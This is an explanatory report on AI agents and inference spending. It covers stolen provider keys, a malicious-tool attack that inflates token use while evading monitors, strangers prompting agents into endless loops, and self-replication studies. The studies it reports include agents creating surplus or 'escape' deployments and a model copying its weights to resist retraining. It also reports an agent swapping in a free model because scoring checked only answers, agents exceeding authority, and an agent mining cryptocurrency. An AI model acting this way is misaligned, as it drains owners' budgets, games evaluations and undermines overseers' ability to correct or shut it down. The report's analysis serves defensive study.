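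In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe how one resale business works. They set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. Bots first scan the internet for AI servers that don't require a login. Within about two to eight hours, other machines test which models each server offers and how well they respond. A site called silver.inc then sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

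The 35,000 sessions overstate the size of this business, because by late January 60% of the traffic came from a separate group looking for ways into companies' internal systems. Cohen and Fogel also work for a company that sells protection against such attacks. Still, people who can resell inference have a reason to want far more than they could use. At silver.inc's discounts, METR's stolen credits would have sold for between $240,000 and $360,000, though METR doesn't report that the attacker sold them. In May, METR faced another group of attackers, who seemed to be after money and may have been looking for access to advanced models.

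Some of the servers in Fishbein's own scans were relays, which hold keys for several providers and forward requests to them. Many required no login, so a stranger could spend the owner's money without seeing a key. A credential broker that keeps keys away from an agent would have the same weakness if anyone on the internet could use it.

Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes resellers that open large numbers of accounts to collect free credits, instead of stealing access from other customers. One of them, Poison Claude, charges 5% to 15% of the official price for Anthropic's models and accidentally revealed that it had 872 active users. Willison (2026) summarises Matt Lenhard's investigation into similar resellers, mostly in China, which also send customers' requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots. The company then pays for the calls, even though its key never leaves its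 own server.

### Making the agent do the spending

An attacker can also make the agent waste money without taking the key. The model reads its tools' replies, so whoever runs a tool has some influence over what the agent does next. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a malicious tool could raise the cost of a task without making the agent fail.

In their experiments, the attacker controlled one tool server and couldn't change the model, the agent or the user's request. The altered tool still gave the correct result in the end, but first it led the agent through a series of unnecessary calls with very long outputs. A search program adjusted the tool's wording to solve this problem:

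maximise E[*C*], subject to Pr[success] ≥ *p*

*C* is the number of tokens the model writes during a task, and *p* is the lowest acceptable chance that the agent still completes it. The second condition makes the attack hard to notice, because a user who gets the right answer has little reason to check how the agent reached it.

Earlier attacks of this kind mostly tried to get one very long reply out of a model, so the maximum length of a reply limited the damage. An attack spread over several replies can use up to that maximum in each one. In these tests the maximum was 16,384 tokens and the budget was six tool calls, which allows about 98,000 tokens in total. The worst case used 90,298.

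Zhou and colleagues tested six models on two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL. These four results show the range:

| Model and tasks | Normal output tokens | Tokens under attack | Increase | Normal success rate | Long run and correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B, BFCL | 157 | 68,464 | 436 times | 95.4% | 76.3% |
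| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 times | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The figure of 658 times is so high mainly because the normal task is so small. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, 87 tokens of output cost about a third of a cent and 57,255 cost $2.29. A customer-service agent that handled a thousand attacked tasks a day would waste nearly $2,300 a day, plus the cost of the extra input. In the earlier example of a coding session with 100,000 tokens of output, one attack of this size would increase the output by a little over half, which the owner might mistake for normal variation.

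Zhou and colleagues asked the model to monitor itself for suspicious behaviour, and had two safety models judge the full record of each run. These monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. That isn't very surprising, because safety models mostly look for harmful content, and a long series of routine tool calls doesn't contain any. Limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the maximum cost, but the attack usually still worked and used as much of the allowance as possible.

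Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's tool use with its normal pattern. That seems promising for simple tasks, where counting tokens would reveal a jump from 87 to 57,255. It would be harder for open-ended work with no normal length. Owners can also prevent the attack by being more selective about which tool servers they connect.

All of these tests ran in a simulator, on tasks that needed only one tool, with models that are now well behind the best. Newer models may be quicker to detect a tool that wastes tokens. *Clawdrain* (2026) applies the same idea to OpenClaw agents, but none of the losses in the table of thefts came from an attack like this. Someone who makes an agent waste tokens usually gains nothing beyond harming the victim, whereas a thief can sell a stolen key.

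### Asking an agent to do endless work

A stranger can sometimes waste an agent's resources just by asking. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues describe how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to cause trouble for a group of OpenClaw agents. The agents had their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of a shell. The researchers made four attempts to get agents stuck in a loop, using requests from someone who wasn't their owner.

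The first attempt failed because an agent called Ash agreed to watch for changes to its files but stopped after about three minutes. In the second, the researcher asked Ash to keep updating a file while checking whether it was out of date. Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources among the problems, but it left the scripts running and offered to build a bigger version.

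In the third, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of another copy of itself, but sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. In the fourth attempt, the researcher told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and began designing a system for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for.

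The conversation itself would have cost only $2.40 even if all 60,000 tokens were billed at Claude Fable 5.2's output price, although re-sending the history could add to that. The jobs that agents leave running are more worrying because they continue after everyone has forgotten the conversation. Flux also scheduled a job to check for messages from Ash indefinitely. If a job like that woke an agent every 30 minutes and sent 20,000 tokens of fresh input each time, it would cost about $230 a month at Fable's price.

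Another test used up storage instead of tokens. A researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a file about her that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until the email server stopped working. The agents never warned their owner that they were filling up the storage.

This was a small, exploratory study with buggy software, so it can't show how often such attacks would work. It does show that a stranger can get an agent to waste its owner's resources without a malicious tool or a stolen key. An agent that accepts requests only from its owner would be much harder to exploit this way, but a public support chatbot has to take requests from strangers.

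### Telling who is spending

The owners of the stolen Gemini keys suspected theft because they hadn't made the calls themselves. If an agent also has access to a key, the key's owner has to consider that the agent may have made any unexplained calls. The provider sees similar traffic in either case. OpsMatters' *What Is LLMjacking?* (2026) notes that stolen model use is hard to detect because it blends in with normal traffic, and an agent's unauthorised calls would blend in at least as well.

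The network address can help distinguish a thief from the owner's agent. A thief's calls usually come from a new address, while an agent calls from its owner's machine whether it is manipulated or acting alone. Okta recommends limiting keys to known addresses where the provider allows it, which would stop many thieves but wouldn't affect the owner's agent. The limit can also fail against a thief, since METR's attacker could get back into the researcher's server and might have been able to make calls from there.

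To find out whether someone manipulated the agent, an investigator needs the agent's own records. A transcript might show that the spending began after an outsider's message or an unusual reply from a tool. If it shows neither, the agent may have decided to spend the money itself. But the transcript may be little help if the agent made its calls through a script, as in the $453 Codex case.

People can misread what agents are doing even while watching them. Before Shapira and colleagues began their planned tests, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and took one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them to continue every few messages.

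What the owner should do next depends on the cause. Replacing a stolen key stops the theft as long as the thief can't get the new one, which is why METR also had to shut down the server. If a malicious tool is making the agent spend, the waste will continue on the new key until the owner removes the tool. If the agent is spending on its own initiative, it will probably find the new key in the same place as the old one.

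## Could an agent gather computing power for ends of its own?

Nobody seems to have documented an agent buying model calls to serve a goal of its own. In the $453 Codex case, the agent was almost certainly trying to finish its owner's work. The idea that agents might gather computing power for themselves comes from an older argument about goals, and researchers have since tested parts of that argument.

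### Why computing power helps with almost any goal

In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. He argued that unless its designers took special care, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself, because all of these would help it win more chess. In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

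The agent doesn't have to value computing power for its own sake or be afraid of shutdown. For an agent that can reach a provider key, the argument has four steps:

1. The agent pursues a goal over a long period and chooses actions that help with it.
2. Extra model calls make success more likely.
3. The calls cost the agent little or nothing that it cares about.
4. Nothing in its training or instructions outweighs the benefit.

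The second step is usually true, but the added benefit shrinks quickly. If each independent attempt at a task has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^*n*, which is 97% for ten attempts. An eleventh adds less than one percentage point. A person paying $11 per attempt would probably have stopped by then, but an agent using someone else's key pays nothing, so even a tiny gain is worth having if it doesn't count its owner's bill as a cost. With provider keys, then, a lot depends on the third step.

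*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) connects the argument to how companies train agents. Developers increasingly train agents to pursue long tasks, which an agent is more likely to finish if it keeps running and controls more resources. Training could therefore unintentionally reinforce a habit of securing resources.

### Objections to the argument

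In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine instrumental convergence. He asked what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do, and found that it would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more options later. But he didn't find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources. He concluded that the tendencies he did find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, at best.

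Gallow's third tendency suggests that some agents might collect keys, since a key gives an agent more options. But extra options aren't always worth the effort of getting them. For example, an agent that only wants to finish a report on time gains nothing from being able to start a hundred instances a minute before the deadline.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by another philosopher, David Thorstad, criticises the mathematical side of the argument. The best-known theorems, by Alex Turner and colleagues, concern agents that act optimally for a given reward. They show that in many simple environments, most possible rewards make it optimal to keep options open. Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish that real AI systems are likely to seek power on a scale that would disempower humanity, which goes far beyond keeping options open in a mathematical model.

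Both objections are strong against the claim that any sufficiently capable agent will hoard computing power. They are less reassuring about the agents companies are building, because training shapes those agents' goals and could make them much less or much more interested in resources than an agent with randomly chosen goals.

Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains why training might lead agents to seek extra computing power. Models usually have a limited amount and have to finish the task before it runs out. An agent that obtains more is more likely to finish and get its user's approval, which is what its training rewarded. In one METR test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the password to an account for using GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, but the account had run out of credits. The agent recognised that the task called for GPT-3.5, but it also noted that the scoring checked only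 its answers, so it used a free AI model it found online instead.

This is close to what the theory predicts. The agent lost access to inference and found another supply without asking. But it was still trying to complete the assigned task, or at least to appear to have completed it. Wiblin considers that motive the main reason a model in mid-2026 might secretly run extra agents. Showing that an agent was gathering computing power for its own ends would require evidence that it carried on after the task was finished, or used the power for something that didn't help with the task.

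### The steps of rogue replication

Rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves and avoid shutdown, is a more extreme version of the same worry. Air and colleagues credit METR with describing it as a distinct threat in 2024. An agent would have to get access to a model it can run, get money or credentials to pay for it, start new instances and survive attempts to shut them down. A provider key makes the first three steps much easier but makes surviving shutdown harder.

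An agent that runs on a closed model can't normally reach its own weights, but with a provider key it can use the model without them. Wiblin reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, so a rogue agent would have to persuade someone to help or get around the rule to get them. The agent could use an open-weight model instead, but that would usually be less capable.

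**Money or credentials.** A provider key is already tied to an account, which may have a credit card on file. But the agent can use the key to buy only what the provider sells. It can't use an ordinary key to rent a server from an unrelated company unless it first sells the access to someone else.

**Running instances** has been a serious obstacle for some models. In Air and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target server in all 36 runs, but set up a working copy of a model in only two. It usually failed to move the weights to the server. A provider key would have let it start an instance with a single web request.

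Relying on a provider's key is a weakness for an agent trying to survive shutdown, because cancelling the key stops every instance that depends on it. The agent could collect keys from several providers, but this would depend on none of them noticing.

Companies now treat replication on its own as less of a warning sign. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases. A company can still take rogue agents seriously by watching for other dangerous abilities, but under these changes a model's ability to copy itself won't automatically trigger new protections.

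### Early tests of self-replication

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into obtaining resources and model weights, setting up copies on new hardware, and keeping them running. In the published results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, where success meant solving a task at least once in ten tries. The tests scored these skills separately, so a good result didn't show that a model could carry out the whole process.

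Air and colleagues also report that scores on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts to replicate. These are the most useful findings from the early tests because they separate the models' ability to replicate from whether they tried to do so unprompted.

*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark in which models work from a command line, found that eight models succeeded on 65% of model-task combinations. It counts copying a file on the same machine as a simple form of replication and copying to a neighbouring machine as a harder one, so the 65% includes much easier tasks than spreading across the internet.

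These tests all concern copied programs or weights, and none measured whether an agent would use a provider key to buy more inference.

### Agents that manage their own copies

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would make too many copies of themselves when nobody had told them to copy themselves. The study covered 21 setups, using 18 models with extended reasoning switched on or off for some. Each setup had ten runs in each of two scenarios. The agents worked on a Kubernetes cluster and had the tools to start more copies of their own service.

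In the first scenario, the agent's service was overloaded, and its instructions were to take "appropriate measures" to bring the load back to a healthy level. Three copies were enough, and Zhang and colleagues counted a run as overuse if the agent went beyond three.

In the second, an automated process kept shrinking the service to free up resources, while the agent's main job was to keep the service available. Scaling up the existing deployment (the group of copies that Kubernetes managed together) helped only briefly, because the process shrank it again. The agent could solve the problem only by creating a separate deployment, which Zhang and colleagues call an escape. Overuse here meant creating more new deployments than necessary.

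| Model | Overuse, busy service | Overuse, shrinking service | Escapes, shrinking service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |

Zhang and colleagues say that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Their full results support this only if overusing resources in a single run counts as a pronounced tendency. In the first scenario, 14 of the 21 setups overused resources at least once, but only seven did so in at least half of their runs. In the second, 11 did so at least once and eight in at least half of their runs.

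The Claude models' results changed the most. Claude Sonnet 4 never went beyond three copies when the service was busy, but created too many deployments in nine of its ten runs when the service was shrinking. Zhang and colleagues interpret shifts like this as a response to a threat to the agent's survival. That is possible, but the agent's job was to keep the service running, so a perfectly obedient agent would also have tried to save it. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

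In an example from a later report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a new deployment, which should have solved the problem. It then saw that the old deployment was still shrinking and created another new one, apparently because it misread this as a sign that its first fix hadn't worked. An owner would still have to pay for the extra copies, but this looks more like confusion than an attempt to expand.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happened when the instructions for the busy service forbade using the cluster's resources. o4-mini made a copy in 20% of runs, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies. They write in their discussion that the whole Claude series complied, but their results table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every run. Such an instruction is hard to follow when the agent must also reduce the load, which Claude Sonnet 4 apparently prioritized.

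Zhang and colleagues then added a warning that if the agent failed, someone would shut it down and replace it. This raised the share of runs in which o4-mini made copies from 20% to 30%, and its overuse from zero to 20% of runs. They see this as a worrying sign that the threat made the model less likely to follow the rule. But each condition had ten runs, so copying increased by one run and overuse by two. The other three models in this comparison, the two Claude models and a version of Qwen3-32B, did not make more copies after the warning.

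Extended reasoning before acting seemed to reduce overuse, which fell in the busy scenario from 70% to 50% for Qwen3-8B and from 100% to 80% for Qwen3-32B. In one example, Qwen3-8B made a second copy, saw that the load was still high and checked whether the copy was working yet before adding more. An agent that checks the effect of its last purchase before making another should also waste less money on model calls.

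*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the shrinking-service scenario and is the source of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet example. Its results table is identical to the one from Zhang and colleagues, and the two groups share several members, so it adds no independent evidence. The results may not apply to current models, because this test leaves out newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the report covers elsewhere.

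Only this experiment involves provider calls. A copy of an open-weight agent had its own weights, but a copy of a closed model's agent kept calling the provider and contained only the program and its settings, so it was quick and cheap to make. Zhang and colleagues call the computing cost of these copies negligible and leave the risk of exhausting a budget to future work. An idle copy does cost almost nothing, but one as busy as a typical coding agent could cost $10 or $20 an hour.

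### Copying a model onto hacked servers

Air and colleagues tested the hardest part of rogue replication. They told agents to break into a server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and get the copy running. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Weights copied | Success rate, excluding refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 9 of 124 |
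| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 16 of 59 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% | 12 of 82 |

The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because they ran through their providers and had no access to their own weights. If this happened outside a test, the new machine would be running a different model from the agent that set it up. An agent with a goal of its own would have to rely on the Qwen model to pursue that goal, and that model might have different tendencies or do the job badly.

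Refusals greatly affect some of these figures. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate is 33% excluding refusals and 15% counting them. The 15% figure is a better guide to what happens when someone simply gives the model this instruction, but the 33% figure is more relevant to a determined user, since Air and colleagues could get around the Qwen models' refusals by describing the task differently.

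Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make more copies. Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. They gave it one prompt, and nobody intervened after that. But the full process is unreliable for at least some models. In separate tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded at the first, second and third steps 19%, 9% and 6% of the time, excluding refusals. If the steps were independent, all three would succeed about once in 930 tries.

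The servers were easy targets. Each had one deliberate weakness and no active defences, and already had the expensive graphics processors needed to run the model. Air and colleagues also gave the agents the server's address. They expect that finding a server both suitable and vulnerable would be the main bottleneck in the real world.

The trend is more worrying than any single figure. Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released in May 2025 and February 2026. The strongest models available now are newer than those tested, and are probably better at this than Opus 4.6, at least when they don't refuse.

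But these agents copied themselves because people told them to. Other tests give some evidence of what models try to do without such an order. In one, cited by Air and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. This shows that a model can resist a change to its goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, though the researchers set up the situation to provoke it.

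### Evidence from outside these tests

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored them. METR looked for what agents would need to start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust.

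METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to complete them or appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, METR didn't know of any agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. This suggests that an agent's plausible motive for a rogue deployment was mostly to get more resources for its assigned task, as in Wiblin's explanation.

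METR had unusually good access, but companies could leave the project without public notice and could remove non-public information about themselves from the report. A company with an alarming case might therefore have kept it out. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes some cases nearly as severe as setting up a minimal rogue deployment, but those agents appeared far from able to keep one running against a serious effort to shut it down.

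The case that sounds most like an agent gathering resources for itself comes from Alibaba. In *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 technical paper, the company's researchers describe training an agent called ROME through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training reinforces the successful ones. They report that ROME diverted some of the training machines' processors to mining cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks called for this. Alibaba's firewall flagged suspicious traffic, and the researchers matched it to times when the agent was running code.

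The published account doesn't establish that ROME was mining to pay for its own inference, though mining would be an obvious step for an agent that wanted to do so, because it turns computing power into money. To show that ROME had this plan, the researchers would need to explain whose wallet received the coins, whether the agent could spend them and what it wrote before it started mining. An agent trying out many commands might also run mining software because it had seen people do so in its training data, without any use for the proceeds. ROME was also using processors it already had access to, so it wasn't buying inference.

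The July break-in at Hugging Face is harder to dismiss, because some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access for the group, but they were still mainly looking for answers to their tests. The evidence so far better fits agents that go much too far to complete a task than agents with a lasting goal of their own. That is only partly reassuring, because an agent seeking more computing power for a task can take the same key and run up the same bill.

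### How long would the money last?

A group of agents that pays for its own inference can keep going only as long as it has money. Suppose it starts with a budget *B* and runs *N* instances. Each instance costs *c* dollars an hour and earns *r* dollars an hour. The group loses *N*(*c* − *r*) dollars an hour, so if it earns less than it costs, it lasts

*T* = *B* / (*N*(*c* − *r*))

hours. Peter Steinberger's hundred Codex instances cost about $18 an hour each. If a similar group had a key with a $600 cap and earned nothing, it would last 600 / (100 × 18) hours, or 20 minutes, provided the cap really did stop further calls.

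| Instances | Cost per hour, each | Earnings per hour, each | How long $600 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $18 | $0 | 20 minutes |
| 100 | $18 | $9 | 40 minutes |
| 100 | $18 | $17 | 6 hours |
| 1 | $18 | $0 | 33 hours |
| 1 | $1.50 | $0 | 17 days |

A group that earns half of its costs lasts only twice as long as one that earns nothing. Earnings make a big difference only when they nearly cover the costs, and once they cover them fully, the budget no longer limits the group. The provider could still end the group by cancelling the key.

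The last row is for an open-weight model on a rented server. Air and colleagues estimate that a server able to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, so an agent trying to keep running as long as possible might do better with a cheap model than with a strong one. But the cheap model would probably be worse at earning money and avoiding detection.

Some evidence suggests that *r* was close to zero for recent models. Wiblin reports that METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access, and told it to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of its four runs. To cover a cost of $18 an hour, it would have had to earn $1,728 in that time. Four runs is a small sample and stronger models are now available, so this shouldn't reassure anyone for long. But an agent that can't earn money honestly has to rely on its owner's budget or on theft.

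Theft could pay for much more. The $600,000 in credits that someone stole from METR would have paid for 66 instances, at $18 an hour each, for the full three weeks. An agent that found a new key whenever the old one stopped working could keep running without earning anything, although each theft would give someone another chance to notice it.

An agent could also pay for inference from a digital wallet if it found a company that accepted such payments. It wouldn't need anyone's provider key, so no key owner would see the charges or could cancel the access. The seller could still refuse its requests, and the wallet would eventually run out of money. A model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family has already spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it found during a test, so paying is unlikely to be the hard part.

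The formula gives how long a group of instances can keep running, but not how much harm it can do before the money runs out. Suppose an attempt to break into a company's network costs $200 in model calls. The $600 that would keep a hundred instances running for 20 minutes could then pay for three attempts.

These attacks might pay for themselves even if most attempts failed. If one attempt in 20 led to a key that an agent could use for $6,000 worth of calls before anyone cancelled it, each attempt would bring in $300 on average and cost $200. A spending cap on the first key would then no longer limit how long the group could keep running.

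## Which spending limits stop an agent, and which only report?

A spending limit stops an agent only if the provider, or a program between the agent and the provider, refuses the agent's next call. Hard caps and empty prepaid balances do this, usually after a short delay. Spend alerts send a message but let the calls continue. The developer whose Codex session spent $453 had set a $600 monthly limit, but it worked only as an alert.

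### What happens at each kind of limit

With prepaid billing, the owner buys credit and each call uses some of it. When the credit runs out, OpenAI refuses further requests with the error code `credit_balance_exhausted`. The refusals may start late, so the balance can go below zero, and OpenAI then deducts the difference from the next purchase. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* tells customers not to rely on the balance as an instant cutoff. For Google's Gemini models, a zero balance stops every key in every project on the billing account, according to Google's *Billing* guide.

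Automatic recharge removes that stop. When the balance falls below a threshold, the provider charges the owner's card and the calls continue. OpenAI switches this on by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing. Customers can cap automatic purchases each month, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't limit usage. An owner with $300 of credit and a $600 monthly recharge limit could lose $900.

Providers also set their own monthly ceilings, which are often too high to protect a small customer. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. In *Should all users have hard spending caps?*, an OpenAI customer who spent about $200 a month reports an assigned limit of $200,000. A former developer at the customer's company had misused one of its keys, and the customer noticed because the account's automatic top-up ran twice in a day instead of once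 a month.

Owners can set lower limits for a whole organisation or for one project, which Anthropic calls a workspace. Google's keys have no billing settings of their own, so owners can cap a single key by putting it in its own project. This also works at OpenAI and Anthropic.

A rate limit controls how fast an account can use a model. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, the limit for Claude Fable 5.2 is 500,000 tokens of uncached input and 100,000 tokens of output a minute. Using all of that costs $8 a minute at list prices, so an agent could reach the tier's $500 cap in about an hour. Cached input doesn't count towards the limit. The tier allows 4,000 requests a minute, and if each re-read 100,000 cached tokens, they would add $80 a minute. Anthropic's ramp limits, which restrict how quickly usage can grow, exclude both cached input and batch jobs.

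Limits in the harness, such as a maximum number of turns or Claude Code's dollar budget, can stop an agent between calls. They don't cover a script that calls the provider directly.

An agent's software may mistake a spending cap for a rate limit, which clears by itself, because OpenAI returns error 429 for both. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate codes for the assigned limit, the organisation's cap, the project's cap and an empty balance. A script that checks only for 429 may keep retrying for days. Monthly caps reset on the first of the month, so a forgotten script could then start spending again.

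### Four companies compared

The table combines those documents with OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and two AWS guides, one on budgets and one on project spend limits. AWS is the reseller in the table because its Bedrock service sells access to other companies' models.

| Company | Refuses calls | Only notifies | Applies to | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hard spend limit, if switched on; assigned monthly limit; empty prepaid balance; rate limits | Spend alerts | Organisation or project | Not instant, no figure given |
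| Anthropic | Tier cap; limits the customer sets; rate and ramp limits | None listed with its limits | Organisation or workspace | No figure given |
| Google (Gemini) | Tier cap; project cap; empty prepaid balance; rate limits | Alerts-only budgets | Billing account or project | About 10 minutes for project caps, up to 24 hours for cost graphs |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Project spend limit, for some customers; budgets with an automatic action | Ordinary budgets; anomaly alerts | Account or project | Usually 8 to 12 hours between budget updates |

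Some of these caps have gaps. A limit on Anthropic's default workspace might not count or stop sessions of Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted agent service, but the organisation's limit does both. Google warns that batch jobs and agent sessions can exceed a project cap. AWS has released its project spend limit to only some customers. For everyone else, a Bedrock budget only sends alerts unless the owner connects it to something that blocks access.

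Many of these controls are new. In *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, Baker (2026) counts five launches between June and August. Baker, who writes for a company that sells software-spending tools, rightly notes that each company can cap only the spending it bills. The Codex scripts could use either OpenAI or Gemini, so a $600 cap at each would have left $1,200 at risk.

### A $600 limit and an $812.47 bill

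Before the July incident, the Codex owner had set a $600 monthly limit for the organisation, alerts at 80% and 100% of it, and a $600 monthly limit on automatic recharges. During the burst, OpenAI charged the owner's card $114.99, $110.74 and $103.52. Spending for the month still reached $812.47. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the owner concludes that the limits worked as notifications, and that a spending limit should either stop calls or be labelled as not doing so.

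The recharge limit didn't help because the three charges came to only $329.25. The burst cost about $453, so the rest presumably came from credit already in the account.

OpenAI's spending limit had changed meaning over the years. When the company introduced project caps in 2024, Willison (2024) was relieved to read on the settings page that "subsequent API requests will be rejected". A user in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes later wording that described a soft threshold after which requests would continue. Not all customers noticed the change, and one reports in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* that a project reached $1,800 on a $1,000 cap. Another user replies that hard limits hadn't worked for about a year, but the first insists they had stopped projects five days earlier. Baker dates the removal of hard limits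 to earlier in 2026.

OpenAI's *Changelog* records new hard spend limits for organisations and projects on 22 July, three days after the burst, which is too soon to assume the incident prompted them. The current documentation separates alerts from hard limits, as the owner had asked. But entering a monthly amount still doesn't set a hard limit unless the customer also turns on "Enforce a hard limit".

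A hard $600 limit might have blocked only the last $69 of the burst. The rest of July's spending came to about $359, or $12 a day if spread evenly over the other 30 days, so the account would have spent about $216 before 19 July. That would have left room for the first $384 of the burst. The limit would also have cut off the owner's live application for the remaining 12 days of July.

A monthly cap is poor at stopping a short burst because it has to leave room for a whole month of normal use. On this account, a daily cap of $30 would have left plenty of room for the application and stopped the burst at about $30, plus whatever got through before the cap took effect. OpenAI's new limits are monthly, so an owner who wants a daily cap has to use another service or build one.

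### How much gets through before a cap takes effect

A provider has to add up the cost of recent calls before it can refuse the next one. If an agent spends at most *r* dollars an hour during the delay, and the delay in measuring and enforcing is *d* hours, then

excess spending ≤ *r* × *d*

An agent spending $50,000 an hour could spend up to $12,500 during a 15-minute delay. The table applies the formula to spending rates from earlier cases, assuming that each rate could continue for the whole delay.

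| Spending rate | 10-minute delay | 15-minute delay | 12-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19 an hour, one looping coding agent | $3 | $5 | $228 |
| $1,200 an hour, the theft from METR | $200 | $300 | $14,400 |
| $50,000 an hour, the accounting agent | $8,333 | $12,500 | $600,000 |

Almost any automatic cap is enough to stop a single looping agent, but the accounting agent needed one that took effect quickly. A $1,000 cap with a 15-minute delay would have limited its $50,000 bill to at most $13,500.

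Google promises some of the fastest enforcement. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announces project caps with an enforcement delay of about ten minutes, and customers must pay for any spending over the cap. Google Cloud's caps act on estimated costs at list prices, because the final figures can take more than a day. Requests already under way run to completion, so the delay in the formula has to include the time they take to finish, which could add hours for a long batch job.

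Owners can build a similar cap on Bedrock. HKU SPACE's *Tokenomics at scale*, a repost of an AWS article, describes one at Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple devices. Every 15 minutes, a program adds up each engineer's spending for the day from Bedrock's logs. At 80% of the daily budget it blocks Claude Opus, and at 100% it blocks Claude Sonnet as well. It never blocks the cheaper Claude Haiku, so engineers can keep working, but their spending has no absolute ceiling.

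If checks run every 15 minutes and an agent is equally likely to cross its limit at any moment between them, it overspends for an average of seven and a half minutes before the next check. At the accounting agent's rate, that comes to $6,250, plus whatever it spends during any delay in the logs. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* offers a choice between exact billing data, which is about an hour old, and logs of individual calls, which are nearly current. Using the logs costs about $15.50 a month, compared with $3.50 for the billing data, and the extra $12 is well worth paying for any account that an agent can drain quickly.

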